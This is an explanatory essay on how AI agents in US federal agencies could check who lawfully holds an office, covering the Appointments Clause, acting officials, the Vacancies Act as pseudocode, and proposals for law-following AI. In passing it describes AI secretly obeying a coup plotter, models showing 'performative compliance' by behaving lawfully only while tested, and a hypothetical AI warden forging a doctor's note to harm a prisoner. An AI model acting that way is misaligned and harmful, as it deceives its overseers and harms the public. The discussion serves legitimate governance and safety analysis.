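# Acting officials, vacancies and delegated authority as tests of AI loyalty to public office

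## Offices, office-holders and the question for an AI

An AI agent in a government agency may draft orders, sort case files or release payments when an authorized official tells it to. Some writers want such agents to serve the public office and the law, whoever gives the orders. One such proposal, law-following AI, calls for developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal actions even when the people they serve order them. These agents would have to know who lawfully holds an office and what that person may order. Both can be hard to establish in the United States, because temporary stand-ins fill many senior federal posts, and judges and government lawyers disagree about who may serve as one.

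### The post and the person

An office is a post that exists apart from whoever fills it. The Supreme Court said in 1867 that the idea includes "tenure, duration, emolument, and duties", emolument being pay. An 1823 ruling supplied a test that courts still quote, which is whether the duties "continue, though the person be changed". *The Appointments Clause* (2025), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, cites both rulings. It also describes an 1879 case in which the Court held that a surgeon appointed by the Commissioner of Pensions to examine pensioners was not an officer, because the work was occasional and done only when the commissioner called. The surgeon did not have to keep a public place of business and had apparently taken no oath.

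Office-based loyalty is an AI's disposition to follow instructions because they come from a lawfully held office acting within its powers, not because of who gives them. Take an agent that manages records for the director of a licensing agency. The director resigns on Friday, and on Monday writes to ask for the file on a pending case. An agent loyal to the person would send it, because it has always followed this person's requests. An agent with office-based loyalty would refuse, and would give the file to the new director, even though it had never dealt with them before. The two agents would also behave differently before the resignation if the director asked for something the office has no power to order, such as a search of a rival's tax records.

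On most working days nobody could tell these agents apart, because the person giving the orders is the lawful director and asks for ordinary things. Office-based loyalty doesn't require the agent to think the orders wise, since a lawful director's poor policy is still the agency's policy.

### The Appointments Clause

The rules on who holds a senior federal office start with the Appointments Clause in Article II of the US Constitution. The President nominates "Officers of the United States" and appoints them with the Senate's consent. For lesser officers, Congress may pass a law allowing the President alone, a court or the head of a department to appoint them without the Senate's consent.

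The Clause does not cover ordinary government employees. The Supreme Court counts someone as an officer if that person occupies a continuing position established by law and exercises significant federal authority, for instance by making rules, enforcing statutes or deciding certain kinds of case. The Congressional Research Service points out that neither a job title nor a place on the organisation chart determines whether someone is an officer.

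Officers are either principal or inferior. Principal officers, such as the Attorney General, generally report directly to the President, and the Constitution requires Senate confirmation for them. Inferior officers do work that someone with Senate confirmation directs and supervises at some level. "Inferior" refers to this supervision and implies little about the officer's importance. The distinction can depend on small details. In 2021 the Supreme Court found that administrative patent judges, whom a department head had appointed as inferior officers, were exercising a principal officer's power because nobody above them in the executive branch could review some of their decisions. The Court fixed this by letting the director of the patent office review those decisions, without requiring the director to review every one.

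US attorneys, who head the federal prosecutors' offices, are inferior officers because the Attorney General supervises them. Congress could have let the Attorney General make permanent appointments to the post, but it has kept it a Senate-confirmed office, which a person normally comes to hold through presidential nomination and Senate consent. Judge Eric Miller (2026), in *USA v. Jackson*, an opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, connects that choice to a 1940 speech by Robert Jackson, then Attorney General, who thought that people with such power over citizens should first win the confidence of both the President and the Senate. Miller also cites Alexander Hamilton, who feared that a President free of the Senate's check would pick personal allies, or people pliant enough to become "the obsequious instruments of his pleasure". The worry about AI agents in government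 is close to Hamilton's, since both concern public power held by someone or something that answers to one person's wishes.

### Filling in

Temporary officials are common because confirmation is slow and people die, resign or leave when a new President arrives. In Stanford Law School's *Who Fills In When Federal Jobs Are Vacant?*, a podcast episode from September 2026, law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell describes constant turnover across thousands of political appointments. By 1998, according to research that Miller cites, temporary designees held about a fifth of the offices that require Senate confirmation.

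An **acting official** temporarily performs the duties of a vacant Senate-confirmed office without being confirmed to it. In April 2026, for example, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche became acting Attorney General after President Trump announced that Pam Bondi was leaving the post, Axios reported in *What to know about Todd Blanche, Trump's new acting attorney general* (2026). The main statute governing who may serve in this way, and for how long, is the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, or Vacancies Act. Where a statute authorizes the service, courts have generally given the acting official the same authority as the absent officer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026).

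The **first assistant** is the top deputy to an office, who by default becomes the acting official when the office falls vacant. In the library example, the deputy director is the first assistant even while the director is still serving. Identifying the first assistant can take research, because the position is designated in different ways. A statute makes the Deputy Attorney General first assistant to the Attorney General. For many other Justice Department offices, a regulation leaves the Attorney General to designate someone. At the Interior Department, an internal manual names the deputy director for operations as first assistant to the head of the Bureau of Land Management. The Justice Department has more than 200 Senate-confirmed officers, and Miller found only two whose first assistants also need Senate confirmation, so for nearly all the others, the deputy who would take over has not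 been confirmed by the Senate.

An **interim appointee** gets the post because someone with the power to appoint chose that person for a limited time. One of O'Connell's comparisons is a congregation that brings in an interim pastor from outside. The important federal example is the interim US attorney, a temporary chief prosecutor whom the Attorney General may appoint for up to 120 days under a separate statute, 28 U.S.C. 546. After that, the district court may appoint one. The Attorney General can pick almost anyone. An acting US attorney, by contrast, must be the first assistant, an official the Senate has confirmed to another post, or a senior employee of the agency, and only the President can choose from the last two groups.

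In **delegation**, an office-holder keeps the office but lets another person exercise some of its powers, through a document called a delegation order. A library director who lets a branch manager approve purchases under $500 has delegated a power, but the branch manager has not become the director. The Attorney General has broad statutory authority to delegate functions to any officer or employee of the Justice Department. But a few courts have held, or at least suggested, that a US attorney cannot delegate certain duties, including the certification that allows a federal juvenile-delinquency case to proceed.

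**Succession** is the line of people who take over if an office-holder leaves or cannot serve. A succession order is a document that sets out that line. Congress has written some lines of succession into statute. For example, if the Secretary of Labor dies, resigns or is removed, the Deputy Secretary performs the Secretary's duties until there is a successor. If the Secretary is ill or away, the Deputy does so until the Secretary returns.

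### Three checks on an instruction

Suppose an AI agent in a federal prosecutor's office receives instructions to stop work on a fraud case and send the file to Washington. They are signed "Acting United States Attorney". An agent with office-based loyalty would need to establish three separate things before complying.

| Check | What the AI has to establish | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
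| Identity check | The sender is who they claim to be | An outsider has stolen the prosecutor's password |
| Office check | This person lawfully holds the office, or a delegation from it | The sender is the person named, but the appointment was unlawful or has run out |
| Powers check | The instruction falls within the powers of the office or the delegation | A lawful US attorney orders something that only a judge may order |

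Passing one check does not establish the other two. A valid digital signature shows who wrote a message but not whether the writer was entitled to the post, and someone who lawfully holds the post can still exceed its powers.

The office check is also the one most likely to require tracing earlier documents. If the sender relies on a delegation order, the agent needs to know whether the person who signed it held the office, and under which appointment or statute. The chain of authority is the sequence of laws, appointments and delegations that links an instruction to a lawful source of power.

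Vacancies make this check harder. In his first term, President Trump dismissed Attorney General Jeff Sessions and made Sessions's chief of staff, Matthew Whitaker, the acting Attorney General. People disputed whether Whitaker lawfully held the office, though nobody doubted his identity or the office's existence. Some argued, as the legal publication Lawfare recounts, that the only lawful way to designate an acting Attorney General was through the Justice Department's own succession statute, which puts the Deputy Attorney General first in line. A federal appeals court later held that the President's choice satisfied the Appointments Clause. But both sides in that appeal had agreed that the Vacancies Act permitted the choice, so the ruling is weak evidence on the statutory argument.

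Sometimes two people claim the same post. The Congressional Research Service's *Interim and Acting U.S. Attorneys Raise Open Legal Questions* (2025) describes a case in South Dakota. In December 2005 the interim US attorney there resigned before her 120-day term was up, and the Attorney General appointed a second one. The district's chief judge maintained that the Attorney General had no authority to do so, and the court named someone else. On January 9, 2006 the executive branch sent the court's appointee a letter purporting to remove him. The President then gave the Attorney General's choice a recess appointment, a temporary appointment that the Constitution allows while the Senate is in recess. This effectively ended the dispute. Until then, an AI agent in that office could have verified both claimants' identities and still not known whose instructions to follow.

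Checking official guidance would not always have helped either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, monitors compliance with the Vacancies Act. According to GAO's *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* as of April 2025, a person who becomes first assistant after a vacancy begins may generally serve as the acting official. Miller reached the opposite conclusion in August 2026 in a dispute over Nevada's chief federal prosecutor. The government has asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling in *United States, Petitioner v. Devonte Devon Jackson, et al* (2026). An agent that relied on GAO's page would have accepted a claimant whom the courts disqualified from supervising the prosecutions before them.

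Proposals, statutes, court rulings, public records and experiments with AI models all bear on at least one of the three checks. The following sections grade each kind of evidence by how much it helps with the office check, so a tool that proves beyond doubt who sent a message can still rank low.

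## Proposals that AI serve the office and the law

Today a leader who wants to do something unlawful needs other people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. Much of the case for office-based loyalty rests on the risk that AI could do those people's jobs, leaving the leader with no need for their cooperation. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes that argument at length.

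### What human staff prevent

Even a dictator needs many people to cooperate, because soldiers, civil servants and the wider workforce can all refuse to work. If AI systems could do all this work and obeyed one person, that person would not need to persuade anybody. Strikes would lose their force because AI could do the strikers' jobs, and eventually the leader could replace loyal supporters too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and cyberattack, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Both were well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025.

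In South Korea in 2024, military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's 2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Tom Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% in a podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, but called the number "very made up".

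Davidson argued in the interview that a coup could succeed if a tenth of a country's military AI secretly obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing during the confusion. Coups work by convincing everyone else that the matter is already settled. An AI that stops work whenever authority is in doubt could therefore help a coup succeed, even if stopping was meant to keep it out of trouble.

The 2025 report predicts some pressure to make government AI follow the law, but it also describes how systems loyal to a leader might be deployed anyway. In one scenario, military officials hurriedly buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. In another scenario, a popular president deploys AI throughout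 the executive branch with only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the courts allow the deployment.

The head of state in both scenarios already holds the office, so he or she would pass the identity check and the office check, and the AI could still help with a coup. Only the powers check would stop it. The coup argument therefore gives a strong reason to reject loyalty to a person, but it offers less guidance when it is unclear who holds the office.

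### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI agent serve its principal, the person it acts for, only within the law. The paper contrasts this agent with an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it might harm its principal too much.

The idea comes partly from agency law, the body of rules about people who act for others. An agent normally has to follow only the principal's lawful instructions, and is personally liable for breaking the law even under orders. Agents also have no duty to follow instructions that "exceed the legal limits on the principal's right to direct action", according to a legal encyclopedia that O'Keefe and colleagues quote. This rule comes close to office-based loyalty, because it would let an agent refuse the former licensing director's request for a file even if sending it broke no other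 law.

O'Keefe and colleagues add that lawmakers use more than punishment to keep powerful organisations lawful. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the commander-in-chief. Civil servants also have a right to refuse unlawful orders, although its extent is unclear.

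The article's prison example shows why punishment might fail with government AI. A prisoner needs daily medicine to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. After the prisoner is rude to a guard, the warden forges a note from the prison doctor to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue under a federal civil-rights statute, and the state will probably cover the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, that statute doesn't apply, because the AI is not a "person". The medical staff aren't liable either, since the AI deceived them, and in a state with strong immunity the prisoner can't sue the state directly. The prisoner then gets no damages, and the AI never faced a lawsuit or prison sentence that could have deterred it.

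This part of the argument has held up fairly well. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) describes a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge. Participants disagreed about whether lawsuits could keep private companies' AI agents within the law, but few disputed that legal liability would deter a government AI agent less than it would a human official.

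O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress use its control over funding to make the government prove, before it deploys AI agents, that they follow the law. Congress would specify the method of proof. The requirement would apply to the most coercive work, such as surveillance, prosecution and incarceration, but might exempt harmless jobs such as designing leaflets for national parks.

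### When the law is unclear

An agent that refuses illegal orders has to decide what is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule than to rely on its own reading of the law, because they worry that it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. The prediction would have to leave out improper influences, so that the agent doesn't treat an action as legal because it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or talk the President into a pardon.

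Predicting court rulings doesn't help much with rules that bind the executive branch but rarely come before a court. It is more useful in disputes over who holds an office, because criminal defendants can challenge the authority of the prosecutors who charge them. But a prediction made before the first ruling may still be wrong, as one based on GAO's guidance would have been in the Nevada dispute.

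The President can also issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, though the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually does this. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agencies to use AI that sometimes refuses to follow such an interpretation. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that Congress could, but they want the case to be airtight because the current Supreme Court is receptive to broad claims of executive power.

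This question would come up often in disputes about acting officials. A president who picks someone for a vacant post can usually count on government lawyers to defend the choice. An AI that deferred to those lawyers would nearly always side with the President's pick, so its own check on who lawfully holds the office would add very little.

Deferring to courts carries a different risk. If one district judge could change how every government AI agent read a law, that judge would have enormous influence, and people would have more reason to pressure judges. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) raises a related concern that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle as AI agents take on legal roles.

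### Objections to law-following AI

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts the legal part of the proposal but doubts the technical part. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. Hernandez Delgado finds precedents in Spain, where investment funds and communities of property owners are not legal persons but have their own tax numbers and can be sued and fined in their own names. Britain's authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, work similarly.

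The technical doubt is whether anyone can build such an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate standard for AI than values chosen by a developer. Hernandez Delgado replies that the law's legitimacy doesn't make it easier to train an AI to follow it, and cites 2025 experiments in which models broke explicit prohibitions. An agent might show only "performative compliance", behaving lawfully during tests and differently once oversight weakens.

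O'Keefe and colleagues concede much of this, saying that nobody yet knows how to make AI agents reliably obey any particular set of constraints. The same difficulty would affect an AI trained to follow ethical principles or to do what its user wants. It is therefore a good reason to keep monitoring agents after deployment, as Hernandez Delgado recommends, but a weak reason to prefer another kind of loyalty.

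Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may look for loopholes, while one that follows the spirit has to judge what a law is for, which reopens the arguments about values that relying on law was supposed to avoid. Participants at the Cambridge workshop likewise asked whether the agent should be a textualist, who sticks to a statute's words, or a purposivist, who looks to its aims.

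Whether an AI agent interprets a statute by its text or its purpose matters for temporary appointments. Suppose an administration finds a sequence of appointments that satisfies every clause of a statute but keeps an unconfirmed person in a post for much longer than Congress seems to have intended. A textualist agent might follow that person's orders, while a purposivist agent might refuse them.

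*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which O'Keefe co-wrote, leaves that choice to designers. It treats obedience to law as a "lower bound" that other safety methods would build on. It also proposes borrowing legal methods and structures, in addition to the content of legal rules. An AI could use lawyers' methods, such as reasoning from precedent, to interpret an ambiguous instruction. It could also copy structures from agency law, under which an agent sometimes has to ask the principal for clarification and rules govern when an agent may hand its duties to a sub-agent.

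Another objection is that law-following AI would obey too well. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and some workshop participants feared that automated compliance would give force to rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply strictly. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan told Davidson that a country can be too stable. The United States exists because part of the British realm broke away illegally. The law can also be vague on basic matters, and Filan gave the admittedly silly example of being only 90% sure that the US Air Force is constitutional, since the Constitution mentions only an army and a navy.

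Davidson accepted that even a careful version of law-following might settle too much in advance. If California tried to secede illegally but with wide public support, an AI army would have to respond somehow, and its designers would already have determined how, perhaps without meaning to. Davidson suggested that an AI might act on its prediction of how the Supreme Court would rule if the justices acted in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, justices who joined a coup could direct the AI. Filan doubted that anyone could define good faith precisely enough.

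I think these objections matter more for revolutions and secession than for a vacant prosecutor's office, where Congress can amend the appointment rules if they prove too rigid.

 

Workshop participants also split over the "legal actor" idea. Some feared that treating the AI as the wrongdoer would draw attention away from its developer. Others thought a court couldn't fairly judge an AI agent without giving it some rights, such as a right to counsel or to appeal. The proceedings support the latter view.

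### Developers' rules and government contracts

AI companies already publish rules for how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its model Claude, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on its aims for Claude but admits that the model may not always live up to them.

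Under its constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published by the California Law Review, quotes this rule and notes that the constitution compares such a refusal to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. The rule clearly applies to coups, but it is less useful when two people claim to be the same district's US attorney, because each may sincerely believe the other is acting illegitimately.

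The rule may also not apply to every model a government uses. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and acknowledges that some specialised models "don't fully fit" it. The essay concludes that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US military. That goes further than the wording it quotes, under which a military model could still follow some or most of the same rules. But an official can't assume that a specialised model will refuse what the public version of Claude would.

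OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, requires its models to comply with applicable laws, according to Kolt and colleagues. It also ranks rules in what OpenAI calls a "chain of command", which refers to the priority of a model's instructions, not to rank in a government department. This ranking can help a model choose between conflicting rules, but the model would need other information to tell whether the user lawfully runs an agency. Kolt and colleagues also object that private companies write such documents with little public input.

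Contracts can also set limits. In a policy post, Forethought doubts that companies can police what governments do with their models, partly because the contracts often forbid the companies to retain any data. The post also mentions a recent conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon that drew Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance.

A contract that allowed any "lawful use" would still have to specify who decides what is lawful. If the agency decides, its lawyers will normally follow the Office of Legal Counsel, so the term adds little to the rules the executive branch already applies to itself. If the company decides, a private firm can overrule the government's reading of its own powers, and may have to do so without seeing how the agency uses the model.

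Forethought would rather have Congress write the rules, perhaps in the defence and intelligence bills it must pass every year. Forethought also supports more work on law-following AI, but lists basic questions that are still open, including which laws an agent should follow and how it should judge whether an action breaks them. It also offers a more modest rule, that government AI must not help to undermine the constitutional order. More people might agree to this rule, though Forethought admits that it would be hard to assess. The rule would also miss most disputes about acting officials, because someone who stays in an acting post two months past a deadline has probably broken the law but has not undermined the constitutional order.

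Forethought also has more practical ideas, such as having agencies keep comprehensive logs of their AI use as federal records and using software to flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body. The logs could help an investigator find out later whose orders an agent had followed, but they wouldn't help the agent decide whether to follow an order when it arrived.

### Who may give the orders

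O'Keefe and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that an AI agent has a single human principal, though they say in a footnote that arrangements with several principals or with sub-agents may be more likely in reality. Their research agenda has ten questions, including how to define an AI agent, which laws it should follow and how strictly. None covers how an agent should find out who lawfully holds the office that its instructions come from.

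Law-following AI, as O'Keefe and colleagues describe it, mainly checks whether an action is legal. Suppose a message from someone signing as acting US attorney tells an AI agent to close a fraud case. Prosecutors lawfully close cases all the time, so an agent that checked only whether closing the case was illegal could go ahead. It would also have to check whether the sender had the authority to make that decision. The agency-law rule about a principal's right to direct an agent is relevant to this question, but O'Keefe and colleagues don't develop it into a way of checking appointments.

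The choice of which laws an AI must follow could leave the same gap. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law, and much less about niche areas. The Appointments Clause is constitutional law, but many of the detailed rules on temporary service are in the Vacancies Act and other statutes. A designer who included only the central areas could easily leave those statutes out.

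The later proposals don't give an AI a method for finding its lawful principal. Some workshop participants preferred to see an AI agent as part of a network of principals, with duties that might extend to the general public or even to "the Constitution". That is closer to how a government agency works, but the agent would still need to know which person can speak for the office. Kolt and colleagues list five decisions for designers who want an AI to follow legal rules: the jurisdiction, the areas of law, the method of interpretation, the level of assurance and the means of enforcement. Finding the lawful principal isn't one of them, although the rules on sub-agents could help an AI reason about delegation orders. Forethought's policy ideas don't include a method for finding the principal either.

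The proposals therefore give little guidance on the office check, though they make a good case for having one. A designer adding one could start with the conditions in the Vacancies Act.

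## The Vacancies Act written as a checking procedure

Much of the Vacancies Act consists of dates, job titles and day counts, so a programmer could turn a good part of it into code. The federal government has about 1,200 Senate-confirmed posts, according to the Justice Department's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court in 2026 to review the Nevada ruling. The Act generally applies to the posts in executive agencies. According to *Federal Vacancies Reform Act*, a web page by the federal audit agency GAO, the Act covers who may serve temporarily, for how long, and what happens when nobody is lawfully doing so. An office check mainly needs the rules on who may serve and for how long.

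### Why Congress set the conditions

Congress passed the Act after years of conflict with the executive branch over temporary appointments. The Justice Department had decided that the earlier vacancy statutes did not bind it, and that the Attorney General could keep people in vacant posts indefinitely by delegating powers to them. A Senate committee called this position "wholly lacking in logic, history, or language", as Miller recounts in the Nevada opinion.

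Rosenberg (1998) wrote in *The New Vacancies Act* that Congress wanted a single way to fill these posts temporarily and wanted to stop Presidents from taking too long to send nominees to the Senate. The courts' figure that temporary designees held one in five of these posts in 1998 comes from the same report. Some of those designees were serving plainly against the Senate's wishes.

In the best-known case, President Clinton made Bill Lann Lee acting head of the Justice Department's civil rights division in 1997. Clinton first appointed him principal deputy in the division, which made him first assistant to someone who was only the acting head. The acting head then resigned, and Lee moved up. Critics objected that Lee had never been first assistant to a properly appointed head, and that a President could not follow one automatic succession with another. Senator Strom Thurmond, who later co-sponsored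 the Act, complained to the Attorney General that nobody could make Lee first assistant once the office was vacant.

Under the committee's bill, only first assistants and officials whom the Senate had confirmed to other posts could serve as acting officials. Some senators pointed out that deputies often leave with an outgoing administration, and that moving a confirmed official would open another vacancy. Congress then added senior agency employees as a third group.

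### The procedure

The pseudocode below, a program in near-English, checks whether the Vacancies Act or another statute lets a person perform the duties of an office on a given date.

```
vacancies_act(person, office, date):

 1  if the Act does not cover the office:            NO

 2  if the last confirmed holder has not died,
    resigned or become unable to serve,
    or a confirmed successor has arrived:            NO

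 3  person must fit at least one of these:
      a  first assistant to the office
      b  President's choice, and now serving in
         another Senate-confirmed office
      c  President's choice, and worked at the agency
         for 90+ of the 365 days before the vacancy
         in a job paid at GS-15 level or above
    if person fits none:                             NO

 4  if the President nominates person to the office
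    and person was first assistant for under 90
        of the 365 days before the vacancy
    and person is not a first assistant whom
        the Senate confirmed to that job:            NO

 5  if the vacancy is due to sickness:               YES
    if a first or second nomination is pending:      YES
    if date falls within a 210-day period:           YES
    otherwise:                                       NO

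may_serve(person, office, date):

 6  YES if vacancies_act(person, office, date) is YES
    or another statute authorizes the service
```

Each lookup also needs a third possible answer, UNKNOWN, for when information is missing. An agent that answered NO in those cases would refuse orders from many lawful officials, and one that answered YES would obey people with no record of an appointment.

Step 1 mostly means checking a list. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act excludes members of the boards that run independent agencies and government corporations, commissioners of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, members of the Surface Transportation Board, GAO's officers and the judges of some specialised courts. A separate statute governs who may act for many inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies, but the Act's time limits still apply. For a few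 bodies, the answer requires a legal judgment. In 2025, for example, a trial court held that the Corporation for Public Broadcasting is not an executive agency and so falls outside the Act.

For step 2, the end of a fixed term counts as inability to serve, though some statutes let an officer stay on afterward.

In step 3, a department head's memo can't replace the President's choice. But some courts have accepted a President's standing succession order, so a program would have to search for such orders as well as individual letters. GS-15 is the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. The 90 days of agency service must come before the vacancy, so a newcomer who falls short on that date can't make up the difference later.

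Step 4 is the bar on nominees. The Supreme Court held in 2017 that it applies to all three groups in step 3. Earlier that year, Noel Francisco had become principal deputy Solicitor General and was serving as acting Solicitor General, the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court. In March, President Trump announced that he planned to nominate Francisco to the permanent post. Francisco hadn't been deputy for 90 days before the vacancy, so the bar would have applied. The Justice Department moved him to another role, probably for that reason, and a new principal deputy became acting Solicitor General.

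### The clocks

The 210-day limit in section 3346 covers the whole vacancy, however many acting officials serve. If one leaves on day 150, a replacement gets the remaining 60 days. While the President's first or second nomination is before the Senate, acting service can continue however long the Senate takes. If the Senate rejects or returns either nomination, or the President withdraws it, acting service can continue for another 210 days. A third nomination does not extend acting service. Six federal appeals courts have held that a nomination also lets acting service resume after the initial 210 days have run out.

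Acting officials can serve longer under a new President. According to FindLaw's online copy of *5 U.S.C. § 3349a*, if a vacancy exists during the 60 days beginning on inauguration day, the 210-day limit starts 90 days after the inauguration or 90 days after the vacancy, whichever is later. This extends the period to about 300 days.

The time limit also depends on the Senate's calendar. If an office falls vacant after Congress has adjourned for the final time in a session, the 210-day period begins when the Senate reconvenes. If the Senate is not in session on the last day of a 210-day period, the period runs until the second day on which the Senate is next in session and receiving nominations.

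Step 6 is necessary because the Act is not always the only route to temporary service. A Senate report on an earlier version of the bill identified about forty provisions for particular offices that the bill would leave in force. Courts have generally let the executive branch choose between such a provision and the Act. In 2018 the deputy director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau argued that only she could be acting director, because under the bureau's own statute the deputy "shall" serve. A trial court ruled that the President could pick someone else under the Vacancies Act. Time limits also depend on which statute the official serves under. Trial courts have allowed a Deputy Secretary of Labor to act for more than 210 days under the Labor Department's own succession statute.

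For US attorneys the other statute is 28 U.S.C. 546, which covers interim appointments. Its 120 days run from the appointment and not from the vacancy, and the Attorney General may not choose a person whom the Senate has refused to confirm to that post. A program would therefore need something like this:

```
section_546(person, district, date):
    if a US attorney whom the Senate confirmed
    has taken office:                                NO
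    if the Attorney General appointed person:
        YES until 120 days after the appointment,
        unless the Senate had refused person
    if the district court appointed person after
    a 120-day appointment expired:                   YES
    otherwise:                                       NO
```

The 120-day limit applies to interim US attorneys, not to acting officials under the Vacancies Act. It is easy to confuse with the Act's own time limit because the same person can claim to serve under one statute and then the other. Sigal Chattah, whose authority is at issue in the Nevada case, became interim US attorney on April 1, 2025. She resigned on July 28, two days before the 120 days ended, and the Attorney General designated her as first assistant the same day so that she could continue as acting US attorney. Sutherland (2026), in *Trump-Appointed Prosecutor Sigal Chattah Loses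 Appeals Court Fight*, correctly applies the 120 days to the interim appointment. A model that had learned 120 days as the limit for acting officials could reject a lawful acting official about three months before the Act's limit.

Congress has also changed section 546 several times. Until 1986 only courts could make these interim appointments. Congress removed the 120-day limit in 2006 and restored it in 2007. An agent checking an older document would need the version in force on the day the official signed it.

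### A resignation on March 1

Suppose the Senate-confirmed director of a federal licensing agency resigns on March 1, 2027. Lena Ortiz has been deputy director since 2025, and a regulation makes the deputy director first assistant. No other statute covers the post. Ortiz automatically becomes acting director.

March 1 counts as day 1, because the 210 days begin "on the date the vacancy occurs". Day 210 is Sunday, September 26. If the Senate is not in session that day but sits and receives nominations on Monday and Tuesday, the period ends on Tuesday, September 28. The President then nominates someone from outside the agency on November 1, and the Senate returns the nomination on January 3, 2028.

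| Date of Ortiz's instruction | State of the clock | May Ortiz act as director? |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2027 | Day 93 of the first period | Yes |
| October 15, 2027 | First period over, no nomination yet | No |
| November 8, 2027 | First nomination pending | Yes |
| June 1, 2028 | Within 210 days of the nomination's return | Yes |
| August 15, 2028 | Second period over, no second nomination | No |

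The second period ends on July 31, 2028 if the Senate is in session that day. It runs for 210 days "after the date" of the January 3 return, so day 1 is January 4. The first period is counted differently, and a program that used the same rule for both would get one of them wrong by a day.

Ortiz's login, signature and job title could stay the same throughout, so an identity check would give the same result on all five dates.

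The other steps apply if a few facts change. If the President had nominated Ortiz herself, she could have continued as acting director, because she had been first assistant for well over 90 days in the year before the vacancy. Suppose instead that the President wanted the agency's chief lawyer to act, and that the lawyer had joined from a private firm on January 15, 2027. The lawyer would have served only 45 days when the director resigned, and could not qualify as a senior employee even by the summer.

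If the same resignation happened on March 1, 2029, after a new President had taken office on January 20, the 210 days would start on May 30. Day 210 would be December 25, almost three months later than in 2027.

### What the agent would have to know

Some inputs are plain facts, such as when the director resigned, when the Senate received a nomination, and whether a new President has taken office. An agent could in principle find these and do the arithmetic more reliably than most people.

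Even a court opinion can give the wrong start date. Miller wrote that Nevada's 210 days began on January 17, 2025, when the last confirmed US attorney resigned. But the office was still vacant on inauguration day, three days later, so section 3349a should have delayed the start until April 20. The Congressional Research Service likewise applies the 300-day period to any US attorney post that was vacant that day. The difference didn't affect the ruling, because the court held that Chattah was never eligible to act. But an agent that copied the date from the opinion would end the first period in August instead of mid-November.

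Miller mentions only one nomination for the Nevada post, on February 11, 2026. If there was no earlier one, the corrected dates also mean that nobody could have served there as acting US attorney under the Vacancies Act for nearly three months, even on the government's reading of who was eligible.

Other inputs depend on records that may be hard to find or may not exist. The Act doesn't define "first assistant". If a Justice Department office has no principal deputy, the title depends on a written designation by the Attorney General, which an agent might not have access to. Having more than one deputy can also make the first assistant harder to identify. In 2022, a trial court concluded that none of the National Park Service's deputy directors was the first assistant who would take over automatically. Under an earlier version of the vacancy law, an appeals court doubted whether internal agency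 documents could make someone a first assistant. The agent would also need personnel records to check the 90-day and pay conditions.

The hardest inputs are legal readings on which courts and government bodies disagree. The best known concerns whether a first assistant must already have been in place when the office fell vacant. The Congressional Research Service describes several others:

| Question | One reading | Another reading |
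|---|---|---|
| Does the Act apply when the President fires the office-holder? | Yes: "otherwise unable to perform" is a broad phrase | No: some have suggested that removal falls outside the Act |
| Does the bar on nominees end if the President withdraws the nomination? | No: it lasts for the whole vacancy, a federal appeals court held in 2025 | Yes: the Justice Department argues that it covers only current nominees |
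| Does a new President get a fresh count of two nominations? | No, according to GAO | Yes, according to the Office of Legal Counsel |
| Can the Attorney General make a second 120-day appointment if the first appointee leaves early? | Only for what remains of the original 120 days, a trial court held in 2025 | Yes, for another 120 days, according to the Office of Legal Counsel |

The question about withdrawn nominations arose with Alina Habba, whom President Trump had nominated as US attorney for New Jersey. Trump withdrew the nomination in July 2025, and the Attorney General made Habba first assistant so that she could serve as acting US attorney. If the bar lasts for the whole vacancy, withdrawing the nomination did not make her eligible to act.

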